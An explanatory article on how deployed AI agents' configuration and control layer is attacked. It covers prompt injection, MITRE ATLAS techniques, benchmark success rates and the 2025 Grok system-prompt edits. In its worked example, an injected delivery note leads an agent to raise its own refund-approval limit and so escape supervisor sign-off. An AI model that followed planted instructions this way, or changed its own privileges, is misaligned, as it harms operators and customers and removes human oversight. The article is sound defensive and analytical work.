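# The configuration and control layer of deployed AI agents as a target for attack

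## What the configuration and control layer of an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as looking up an order, sending an email, issuing a refund or editing a file. The model supplies the language and reasoning, but other software determines what it reads before it starts, which tools and accounts it can use, and whose approval it needs. The configuration and control layer is everything outside the model that sets the agent's instructions and powers and determines who can change or stop the agent.

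The configuration and control layer of an AI agent includes the "harness", in both of the senses below, and the consoles, gateways and release pipelines through which people manage agents. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, uses "harness" for the software that turns a model's output into actions, and distinguishes it from the commercial platform that delivers the agent. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the word more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails under which a model operates, and counts tools separately.

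Sources disagree about how much of the danger lies in this layer. Liu argues that model-level controls alone cannot easily manage the risks of agents, because those risks arise between the model's output and the outside world. Anthropic concedes that attackers can still exploit a well-trained model through a poorly configured harness. By contrast, *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025), a survey of agent security, calls the model itself the primary attack surface, because the mechanisms that make a model perform well also make it possible to subvert.

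### One request, from complaint to refund

Suppose a retailer runs an agent to handle complaints, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a £60 refund.

Before the model reads that message, the retailer's software puts a system prompt in front of it. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation, such as to be courteous, accept returns within thirty days, and never discuss what suppliers charge. Customers normally don't see it. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested eleven models as email agents that either follow the links in a message or block them, using ten different system prompts. One model, GPT-4o-mini, let through under 1% of phishing emails when its system prompt put security first and 97% when the prompt put efficiency first. An instruction to be efficient does not look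 like sabotage, but in this test it removed nearly all of the model's protection. The emails were synthetic and the model is small and now old, so one should not expect the same figures from a current agent.

An agent's settings file specifies the model it uses, its tools, its permissions and its approval rules, and often includes the system prompt. MITRE's *AI Agent Configuration*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI, lists tools, credentials, system prompts and behavioural settings among the usual contents of such files. Attackers collect the files to get this information.

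The message and the system prompt then go to the model. In many organisations they pass through a gateway, a server that forwards requests to models and holds the keys for accessing them. The model returns a request to look up the order, and the agent's tool permissions determine whether the lookup can go ahead. In Anthropic's products, a user can set each action to be always allowed, to need approval, or to be blocked. This retailer lets the agent read orders and issue refunds but not change delivery addresses.

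That last restriction is an instance of least privilege, the rule that each person or program should have only the permissions its task needs. The rule goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Organisations often break it for convenience. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber-security agencies in five countries, gives the example of a calendar bot that can access everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

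The agent also needs credentials to reach the order database and the payment provider. A credential is a password, key or token that proves the right to use a system. It works for anyone who holds it, so a thief with the retailer's payment key can issue refunds without going through the agent. Credentials can be kept in secure stores, but the full catalogue of MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026) notes that people frequently leave them in configuration files because it is easier.

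The retailer requires a supervisor to confirm any refund above £50. The kettle cost £60, so the request waits for a supervisor's approval. The rule only works if the software applies it each time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about systems that check permissions once, at start-up, and keep relying on an "allow" that is no longer valid. Once the supervisor approves, the retailer sends the refund, and the agent's logs record the message, the lookup, the approval and the payment.

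Staff manage all this from a web page. A page that manages a single installation is called a control panel. A company with dozens of agents uses an orchestration console, where it can build, run and change all of them. An automated system called the release pipeline tests, builds and publishes new versions of the agent's software.

Practice varies from one organisation to another, but the usual division of powers looks like this:

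| Part | Who can normally change it | What a change affects |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's message | The customer | That conversation |
| System prompt | The operator's staff | Every conversation from then on |
| Settings file | Developers and administrators, sometimes the agent itself | Every conversation of every agent that shares the file |
| Tool permissions | Administrators; in personal products, the user | All the agent's work, or all of one user's |
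| Approval rule | Administrators | Every action under the rule |
| Credentials | Administrators of the connected systems | Every program that uses the same credential |
| Gateway | The infrastructure team | Every agent whose requests pass through it |
| Logs | Security staff, who should be able to read but not rewrite them | No conversation, but every later investigation |
| Control panel or console | Account holders with editing rights | One agent, or all those under the console |
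| Release pipeline | The software's developers | Every installation that takes the update |

Only the customer's message stays within one conversation, unless the agent saves something from it to memory. Many agents keep a memory, a store of notes that they write during one session and read back in the next. *Bad Memory* (2026), a study of coding agents that maintain their own knowledge files, points out that memory can make a deception last beyond the session in which it occurred. If the retailer's agent saves a false note about refund policy, the note may affect other customers in later conversations.

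### Three ways to misdirect an agent

Someone who wants undeserved refunds can try to manipulate the model, usually through prompt injection, which means planting text where the model will read it and follow it as an instruction. The text might be in an email, a web page or an attached delivery note, and the attacker doesn't need an account or password to plant it. But the injection may fail, and resistance differs widely between models and settings. Unless the agent has some form of memory that carries over between conversations, the attacker also has to succeed again in each new one.

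An attacker who can change the configuration does not need to deceive the model. If an intruder edits the system prompt to allow refunds without proof of purchase, a model that issues those refunds is working as its makers intended, because it is meant to follow the operator's instructions. Training a model to recognise planted instructions does little to prevent this, because the instructions arrive through the channel that the model is supposed to trust.

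An attacker can also replace the software, so that the agent's program or one of its tools does something other than its stated function, whatever the model decides. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* describes attackers who compromise harmless tools already in use and alter their behaviour or redirect their output. For example, the model might request a £60 refund to the customer's card, and the altered tool might send £600 elsewhere. Software and configuration are hard to separate in practice, because some settings files can start programs by themselves.

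Attackers often combine these routes. Suppose the retailer lets the agent edit its own settings file so that it can update the shop's opening hours before holidays. A complaint arrives with a delivery note attached, and the note contains an instruction to the model. An instruction to issue a false refund might work once, but this one tells the model to raise the limit above which a supervisor must approve refunds. After the model complies, larger refunds go out without a supervisor's approval, even in conversations that contain no trick, until somebody notices the new limit. MITRE's *AI Agent* entry describes the same sequence in general terms: attackers use prompt injection to gain influence over an agent, then change its configuration or poison its context to keep that influence.

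The chain can also start outside the model. In one hypothetical scenario from the agencies' guidance, similar to the retailer's case, an agent sorts support tickets and looks up accounts. Its owner adds another company's scheduling component and gives it broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on its old authorisation decisions, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Two of the agencies' remedies apply directly to such chains: forbidding agents to modify their own privileges and denying them write access to logs.

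### How MITRE defines the technique

The catalogue cited above is ATLAS, maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It numbers every known technique so that defenders can be sure they are discussing the same one. The definition of AML.T0081, "Modify AI Agent Configuration", begins, "Adversaries may modify the configuration files for AI agents on a system." According to the entry, these changes are useful to attackers because they outlast any single agent and affect every agent that shares the configuration. Examples include changing the system prompt, knowledge sources or settings of connected tools, and disabling controls that keep a human in the loop. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), which classifies attacks through add-on packages for agents, similarly says that a configuration change affects all of the agent's later operations, including those unrelated to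 the package that made it.

MITRE created the entry on 30 September 2025, as one of fourteen techniques and sub-techniques for agents that it added with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. The definition is narrower than the configuration and control layer because it refers to files, although a neighbouring entry on how attackers discover an agent's configuration also mentions dashboards. Gateways and release pipelines come under other headings.

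MITRE also grades the evidence for each technique. *Updates* (2025) defines "Feasible" as shown to work in research, "Demonstrated" as shown to work in an exercise on a realistic system, and "Realized" as used by an attacker in a real incident. The July 2026 edition still rates AML.T0081 as "Demonstrated", which looks out of date. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a worm that spread through software packages in May 2026 also wrote itself into agents' settings, so clearing the chat history or replacing the model was not enough to remove it. Insiders have also made unauthorised changes, as happened to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025.

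### The weakest-link calculation

The case for worrying about this layer usually rests on the saying that a system is only as strong as its weakest link. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) gives a way to calculate which link is weakest. An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath, each with its cost. The goal costs as much as the cheapest alternative, and when an attack requires several steps, their costs are added together. In Schneier's example, a thief can open a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting through the metal or arranging for a bad installation. If the owner would sell the combination for less than it costs to pick the lock, a better lock doesn't make the safe more expensive to open.

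Now give the retailer's agent some invented numbers, in thousands of pounds of an attacker's time and money. Taking control of the agent costs 40 through the model, 8 through the console and 25 through the release pipeline. These are alternatives, so the system's strength is the minimum:

min(40, 8, 25) = 8

Suppose the retailer buys a far more resistant model and the first figure rises to 400. The minimum is still 8, so the purchase gives no protection against this attacker. If the retailer instead secures the console, raising the cost of attacking it from 8 to 60, the minimum becomes min(40, 60, 25) = 25. The system is about three times as strong, and the release pipeline is now the easiest part to attack. Raising the console's figure above 25 adds nothing until someone strengthens the pipeline too. A better model helps only when the console and the pipeline each cost more than 40 to attack.

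Schneier made the same observation about PGP, an email encryption program. People argued over whether its keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long, although an attacker could far more easily record what the user typed. If the argument carries over to agents, the model's resistance to attack gets most of the attention, as PGP's key length did, but the model is seldom the easiest part to attack.

There is some evidence for this, but it is limited. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) write in *AGENT AUDIT* that many security failures in agents come from the surrounding software and not from model weights alone. Their test set of 42 known flaws includes twelve exposed credentials and ten faults in the configuration of tool connections. But they assembled the set to test a program that scans code and settings, so it naturally leaves out flaws in models and can't be used to estimate how often each kind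 occurs. It is also hard to compare the effort each kind of attack takes. Researchers usually report a model's resistance as the share of attempts that succeed, and there is no obvious equivalent for a missing password on a console.

### Where the assumptions fail for agents

The calculation assumes that the attacker can find all the paths and choose freely among them, that the paths are independent, and that each leads to the same gain.

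Finding the paths is often easy. MITRE notes that an attacker may learn an agent's configuration by asking the agent which tools it has. But not every attacker can use every path. A customer can reach the chat window and perhaps nothing else. If the console is on an internal network, that customer's minimum cost is min(40, 25) = 25, while the cost is close to nothing for an employee who logs in to the console every morning. Because the minimum cost depends on the attacker, Schneier's method requires a description of the attacker as well as of the system.

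The assumption fails in a different way for criminals who attack at scale. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft technical report, argues that most internet users come to no harm in a typical year, contrary to weakest-link reasoning, because a mass attacker has to make a profit on average across all targets. A dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs more than the accounts would bring in. By that reasoning, an odd weakness in one retailer's home-made console may go unused for years. A weakness in a product that thousands of organisations install in the same way is much more dangerous, because the attacker has to pay to find it only once and can then use it against all of them.

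Independence fails most clearly when an agent can edit its own configuration, as with the altered refund limit. Suppose the model's figure of 40 reflects the need to deceive it repeatedly, and deceiving it once takes an effort of only 5. One success is enough to change the setting. Working out which setting to change adds 1, so the whole attack takes 6, less than attacking the console at its weakest. Securing the console would not make this attack harder, but a more resistant model would, and so would removing the agent's permission to edit the file. Because the model helps protect the configuration in this case, it makes little sense to rank the two as separate links.

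Dependence can also help the defender. If every change in the console needs a second person's consent, an attacker must get past both, and the cost rises from 8 for the console alone to perhaps 38 with the colleague included. The essay *weakest link fallacy* takes this objection further, arguing that a properly designed system does not fail when its weakest link fails. Its example is payment card fraud. Someone may abuse a card, but its number soon goes on a blacklist that every card reader checks, so the loss stays small. A daily cap on refunds would limit the retailer's losses in a similar way if the payment provider enforced it, out of the agent's reach.

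The remaining assumption, that every target offers equal gains, is plainly false for agents. Deceiving the model in one conversation may yield a single refund, while the console controls every conversation and the pipeline reaches every customer of the software's maker. If the gains are 50, 500 and 5,000 and the costs are still 40, 8 and 25, the attacker makes a profit of 10 through the model, 492 through the console and 4,975 through the pipeline. The pipeline is now the best target, although the console is the cheapest to attack. Raising the cost of attacking the console to 60 still leaves a profit of 440. With gains of that size, the retailer does better to reduce what a successful attacker can win, by giving each agent its own narrow credentials and keeping the refund ceiling where no console can change it.

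## How well the models themselves resist manipulation

At the start of 2026, it was doubtful that deceiving the model had become a harder way to take over an agent than attacking its configuration and control layer. The argument that this layer is the weakest link depends on that assumption. In February, as VentureBeat reported, Anthropic published tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt at prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

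The figures have since fallen a long way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the test report released with the model in September, gives two successes in 2,800 attempts (0.07%) for the same kind of work. But the two successes came in different scenarios out of fourteen, so an attacker with 200 attempts at each scenario succeeded in 14% of them. Either percentage alone is misleading. The results also depend on who wrote the attacks, whether the attacker could adjust them after a failure, and which safeguards were running.

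### Fixed sets of attacks

The most widely used comparison is a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Gray Swan built it with the British and American governments' AI institutes and several model developers. Participants in public competitions wrote the attacks, and Gray Swan kept about 1,800 that worked against several models. An attack succeeds if the agent does something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money.

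OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results on nearly the same set. The available figures for Google's Gemini 4 models come from *FrontierBreach*, a test built by the security firm PromptArmor that plants attacks in long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan, reported by Anthropic | 15 | 1.0% |
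| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, reported by OpenAI | 15 | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan, reported by Anthropic | 15 | 9.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | PromptArmor | 5 | 2.4% (± 2.2) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | PromptArmor | 5 | 4.3% (± 2.9) |
| GPT-6 Astra | PromptArmor | 5 | 7.6% (± 3.8) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | PromptArmor | 5 | 10.0% (± 4.2) |

The ranking depends on the test. Anthropic's model does much better than OpenAI's against Gray Swan's attacks and slightly worse against PromptArmor's, where the margins of error overlap. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that agents are vulnerable, and the developers have the opposite interest, so it is somewhat reassuring that both sides report attack success rates of 10% or below for the leading models.

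These rates also go out of date quickly. In August, The Decoder reported Claude Opus 5's rate on the Gray Swan benchmark as 2.0% within fifteen attempts. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model, after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results. Anthropic had also changed which safeguards ran during the test, but the newer attacks probably account for most of the rise.

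A developer's in-house test can show even better results. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of planted instructions in its internal evaluation, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the attacker was needed because the company's latest models had already reached the ceiling of the commonly used tests. A model that has practised against one attacker should be expected to do well against it. If each attempt independently has a 0.21% chance of success, at least one of fifteen attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, well below the 8.5% that Gray Swan measured with attacks from outside the company. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such percentages describe OpenAI's test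 environments, not the probability of a breach in a working product.

### Attackers that adapt

A fixed set of attacks doesn't change when a model resists, so Gray Swan runs a harder test by training an automated attacker on the same scenarios in which it will be scored. Anthropic published the results for Fable 5.1 with and without probes, which are programs that inspect what a tool returns and flag anything resembling a planted instruction. Anthropic's own browser test, in the last row, reuses attacks that worked on an older model. Its safeguards include auto mode, which adds a check that blocks dangerous actions.

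| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Without these safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

The coding results are much worse than the 1.0% in the first table because of how Anthropic's software routes requests. To prevent people from misusing the model for hacking, the software hands requests that look like hacking work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, it handed over about 64% of the requests, and every successful attack came through the older model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. It might not have resisted the others,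 though, since the requests that triggered the handover may have carried more dangerous attacks. The handover rule is part of the configuration and control layer, so the test partly measures that layer and not just the model.

Newer models are not always safer. The stronger attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 without probes, but in only 19.47% against Claude Sonnet 5, a model from the same family, with extended thinking on.

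Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test, because real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking and risk detection each time they try. That reasoning fits an attack on the retailer's private complaints agent. It is less convincing for a popular coding agent, because anyone can install the product, practise against it at home for as long as they like, and use only the attack that worked.

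### What a 1% success rate means

Suppose that an attempt to trick the retailer's agent into a false refund works 1% of the time, and that attempts are independent. The chance that a single attempt fails is 0.99, so the chance that a hundred in a row fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, about 0.37. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

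Writing a hundred complaints takes little effort, especially with a program. At Fable 5.1's rate of 0.07%, the attacker would need about 1,400 attempts for the same odds. That is a real improvement, but a patient attacker could still make that many if nobody is watching.

This is why Willison (2025), the programmer who named prompt injection, argues that a defence that works 99% of the time is not good enough. He rejects the common reply that no defence is perfect, and SQL injection is a counterexample. In this attack, once a constant problem for websites, an attacker types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Programmers now have a technique that prevents this every time if applied correctly. If it worked only 99% of the time, Willison argues, nothing that relies on such databases would be safe.

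Real attempts are not independent, though, as the test results show. When Opus 5 was operating a computer, five of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same one of the fourteen scenarios. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 38,000. The February figures for Opus 4.6 have the same pattern. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one success within 200 attempts would be practically certain, yet in about a fifth of the cases every attempt failed.

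A model that ignores a planted instruction today will probably ignore the same instruction in the same situation tomorrow. An average attack success rate of 1% might mean that every situation is slightly vulnerable, or that one in a hundred is completely vulnerable and the rest are safe. In the second case, a hundred identical attempts against one retailer still have only a 1% chance of success, but an attacker who tries once against each of a hundred different retailers has a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic makes a similar point about email, where the attacker needs no particular victim and can send the same message to a thousand inboxes. At a 1% success rate, that message hijacks ten agents on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

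An attacker who learns from each failure also has a better chance on the next attempt, which is how Gray Swan's automated attacker reaches such high success rates. But a defender who notices the failures can block the account or change the system. A 1% success rate is therefore tolerable for the retailer if someone reads the logs, but much less so otherwise.

### Attacks on products in use

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, its coding agent. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic tested it with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, running each ten times, and none succeeded. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for this product, which succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample. His attack never told the model to do anything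 harmful, so there was no obvious planted instruction for a safeguard to catch.

The zero was probably an honest result, but no failures in 72 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4%. The ten repetitions add little, because repeated runs of one scenario are so alike. The 4% limit also applies only to attacks similar to those in the test. Rehberger's attack was of another kind, so more runs of the same 72 scenarios would not have revealed it.

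Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026), from the same month, describes how planted instructions made xAI's public Grok product leak users' full chat histories without the user clicking on anything. Adversa AI sells security testing for AI systems, and its account is evidence of what its own researchers achieved but doesn't establish how many users lost data. The finding is easy to believe given PromptArmor's results, in which attacks succeeded at a rate of 91.4% against Grok 4.5 and 33.3% against Grok 4.7.

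### Can anyone remove prompt injection altogether?

The best-known argument that prompt injection may never be fully preventable comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises on computer security. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, calls it "very possible" that nobody will ever be able to completely prevent prompt injection the way programmers can prevent SQL injection. The press often drops this qualification and reports that prompt injection will never be fixed.

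A database has separate places for commands and data. Once a programmer puts a customer's words in the place for data, the database can't run any of them as a command. A language model instead receives the operator's instructions and the customer's complaint as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to give more weight to the operator's part, or mark the customer's part as data, but the underlying technology still doesn't separate the two. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that an attack will sometimes succeed.

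OpenAI reached much the same conclusion that month, writing that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025) had already found that attackers can get past most published defences by adapting to them.

The case for optimism rests on the newer measurements. In August, The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection for agents that browse the web, since Anthropic had reported no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. A month later, Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in seven of 110 browser scenarios with safeguards off and in none with them on. The result for the protected product has therefore held up, but attacks can still succeed against the model alone.

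Both sides can be right, because David C's argument is about guarantees and the measurements are about frequency. The way models process text doesn't prevent attacks' success rate from falling to one in a million, but no one could know in advance that it had, because testers can only try attacks that someone has thought of. David C's practical advice is to limit what the agent can do by using ordinary software that manipulative text cannot override, and this advice holds at any success rate above zero. One simple version is to reduce an agent's privileges to those a stranger would have while it reads that stranger's message.

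### Which agents are hard to deceive

The premise holds best for an agent like the retailer's, if it runs on a leading model with the developer's safeguards turned on. A stranger couldn't see the system or practise on it, and would leave a record of failed attempts. Under those conditions deceiving the model is slow and unreliable, and an intruder would do better to look for an unprotected console.

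Coding agents, by contrast, still appear vulnerable to manipulation. Gray Swan's stronger attacker succeeded in 36 of 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 even with probes running, and Rehberger got past the default protections of a widely used product. Coding agents read large amounts of text written by strangers and can run programs, so an attacker may need only one success.

The premise fails for many agents that run on other models. PromptArmor's attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases across the 21 models it first tested. The rate was 51.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 72.9% for Beam 1.0, compared with 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon. An operator chooses among these models in the settings file, often partly on price. Anyone else who can edit that file can replace a resistant model with one that is easy to deceive.

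## Grok's system prompt: changes made from inside xAI in 2025

Staff at the company that runs an agent can edit its settings. Three times in 2025, a change made inside xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, altered what its chatbot Grok told the public. xAI blamed the first on an employee's misjudgement, the second on an unauthorised edit by someone it didn't name, and the third on a software update that brought back old instructions.

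Grok is an agent with limited powers. Users of X, the social network that Musk also owns, tag it in a post to ask whether something is true, and it can search X and the web before publishing its reply. Unlike the retailer's agent, it can't issue refunds. But its answers are public, so these episodes are much better documented than a similar change to a company's internal agent would be.

### February: an instruction to ignore sources

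xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025. By the following weekend, users who asked it to name the biggest spreader of misinformation had found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) places the line among Grok's search instructions. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump* (2025) describes reproducing the behaviour once and finding it gone by the morning of Sunday 23 February. It is unclear when the instruction went in, but Grok 3 had been out for less than a week.

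Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, wrote that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" and that Musk was not involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. Reviewers reportedly missed the line before a larger update went live. Jones (2025), in *Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?*, found that Grok was naming Musk again. xAI did not reply when she asked it to corroborate Babuschkin's account, so the attribution to an employee rests on his word.

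The instruction did not work very well. In the conversation that exposed it, Grok still called Musk "a notable contender" for the title. The instruction restricted which sources Grok could use but did not specify what it should conclude.

Days earlier, after Grok told users that Trump deserved the death penalty, xAI staff had added a line to its system prompt to stop it from commenting on such questions until they found the cause. xAI acknowledged this change. An emergency fix can look much like a political edit, because both can be a sentence or two, added quickly, that takes effect in every conversation.

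### May: "white genocide" in replies about baseball

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot on X. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim that Musk has often promoted, in reply to unrelated questions. Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized* gives examples involving video games, baseball and the renaming of a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and also got a reply about "white genocide".

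Users noticed within hours. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped a few hours after they began and that many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before responding late on Thursday. In a statement, most of which IT-Online reprinted, the company said an "unauthorised modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and admitted that whoever made it had circumvented the existing review of prompt changes.

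xAI did not release the wording with that explanation. *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, repeats what Grok told users: that its prompt required it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to bring it up even when the question was unrelated. A chatbot may invent such an answer, as the article warns. Golbeck's reasoning is better evidence. Chatbots' answers normally vary a good deal, she pointed out, but these kept making nearly identical points, so someone had probably written the response in and then made a mistake that caused it to appear far too often.

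The duration may also have been longer than "a few hours". On 15 May, Grok questioned whether the Nazis had murdered six million Jews, saying that numbers can be "manipulated for political narratives". The DeepLearning.AI article reports that xAI attributed this to the same edit, but The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted on 19 May that xAI had not clarified the connection. If the edit was the cause, its effects lasted into a second day.

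### July: retired instructions come back

On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and insulted people with Jewish surnames. In a letter to xAI, members of Congress from both parties counted more than a hundred uses of one neo-Nazi trope within an hour (Rosen, Lankford, Goldman et al., 2025, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*).

xAI published its account late that Friday, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. The text a model receives is often assembled by software from several pieces. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code upstream of the bot, and the new version added instructions that the company had already retired. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering,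 and a third to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. xAI identified these lines through ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. Together, according to xAI, they made Grok echo whatever hatred was already in a thread.

The update was live for sixteen hours before xAI disabled the bot, so it ended at about 3 p.m. Pacific time (6 p.m. Eastern). This fits the independent chronology in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), in which Grok's account began disowning the posts at around 6 p.m. Eastern. xAI said it noticed the problem that morning, so at least three hours passed before it switched the bot off.

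xAI blamed no individual this time. In an August letter to lawmakers, obtained by Jewish Insider, its head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, called the episode "a bug, plain and simple". She wrote that nobody had altered the model's parameters or training, and that other services using the same model were unaffected.

### Why nobody had to deceive the model

None of these explanations involves an outside attacker. In February and May, Grok roughly followed its standing instructions, so resistance to prompt injection was no protection, and the edit took an insider almost no effort. An outsider with write access to a company's stored prompts would have the same power, a possibility that McKinsey's Lilli illustrates.

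Changing the model itself takes much more work than editing its system prompt. Platformer drew a comparison with Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration in which Anthropic made a model constantly bring up the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers had to find the parts of the network that represented the bridge and then amplify them. Two computer scientists who spoke to 404 Media thought Grok's behaviour in May suggested a change to the system prompt, because editing it changes a bot's output very fast, without regard for the side effects.

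It is less clear that the system prompt explains Grok's behaviour in July. The programmer Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison, found it credulous to blame the prompt, arguing that a small change of wording can't push other companies' models into Nazism. Willison replied that even if the prompt did trigger the behaviour, a model that could be triggered so easily reflected a looser approach to safety. Suozzi, Bacon, Gottheimer and other House members similarly told Musk that if removing a filter produces Nazi ideology, a reasonable observer might conclude that the fault is in the training data and the model.

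Lim's claim about the unaffected services, if true, is good evidence that the reintroduced instructions set off the outburst, but it can't show that they were sufficient by themselves. A model trained to refuse such content might only have become ruder when given the same three lines. So the configuration was the cause that xAI could remove within a day, but how much damage it did depended on the model.

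Musk's first explanation, on 9 July, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. This is compatible with xAI's later account, since an instruction to mirror users would make a bot easier for them to manipulate. But Musk's explanation does not account for the cases in which Grok produced Nazi references without any prompting.

### The May remedies, tested in July

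After the May edit, and less than eight weeks before the July failure, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. It also promised a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

xAI did publish the prompts, and this gave outsiders some warning. Over the 4 July weekend, the company added lines telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The Verge reported the change on 7 July, a day before the worst posts. Willison's first guess was that these lines had caused the trouble.

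xAI then blamed other lines in the prompt. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the sentence about offending people who are politically correct appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts. Willison called xAI's manual updates to the public copy "clearly not adequate" and urged the company to automatically update it whenever a new prompt went into use.

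The promise about review is difficult to test because xAI did not claim that anyone had evaded review in July. A rule that a colleague must approve changes to the prompt may not cover a change to the code that assembles it. Reviewers might approve such a change without seeing the finished text that the model would receive. Rosen and colleagues asked xAI which of the checks promised in May it had put in place. In a reply to a different group of lawmakers, Lim assured them of "extensive evaluations" before any update and announced additional testing before release. Either those evaluations didn't catch the returned instructions or xAI had not applied them to this kind of update.

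The round-the-clock monitoring xAI had promised should have helped most, because a person reading Grok's posts can spot a failure whether a prompt, a code change or the model caused it. Yet the July failure lasted sixteen hours, apparently longer than the main burst of replies in May, before the monitoring team existed. The team may not have been fully in place by July. xAI noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July, but a monitoring team limits the harm only if someone on duty has the authority to turn the bot off. That evening, Grok's account credited "the millions of users on X" with helping xAI to find problems quickly.

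### What a published prompt can and cannot show

Publishing system prompts works best when a change is an honest repair. In mid-July 2025, xAI found that its new model, Grok 4, sometimes answered "What do you think?" by searching for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. The company added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis. Because the prompt was public, Willison could link to the exact change, and anyone could confirm it and judge whether it was sensible.

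But reading the earlier prompt might not have revealed this fault. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion and should align with its maker. A similar puzzle arose in April 2025, when Grok stopped naming Musk and Trump as leading spreaders of misinformation, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder inferred that the company might also be steering Grok by other means, such as further training. Babuschkin answered "Good point" when someone called for openness about those controls too.

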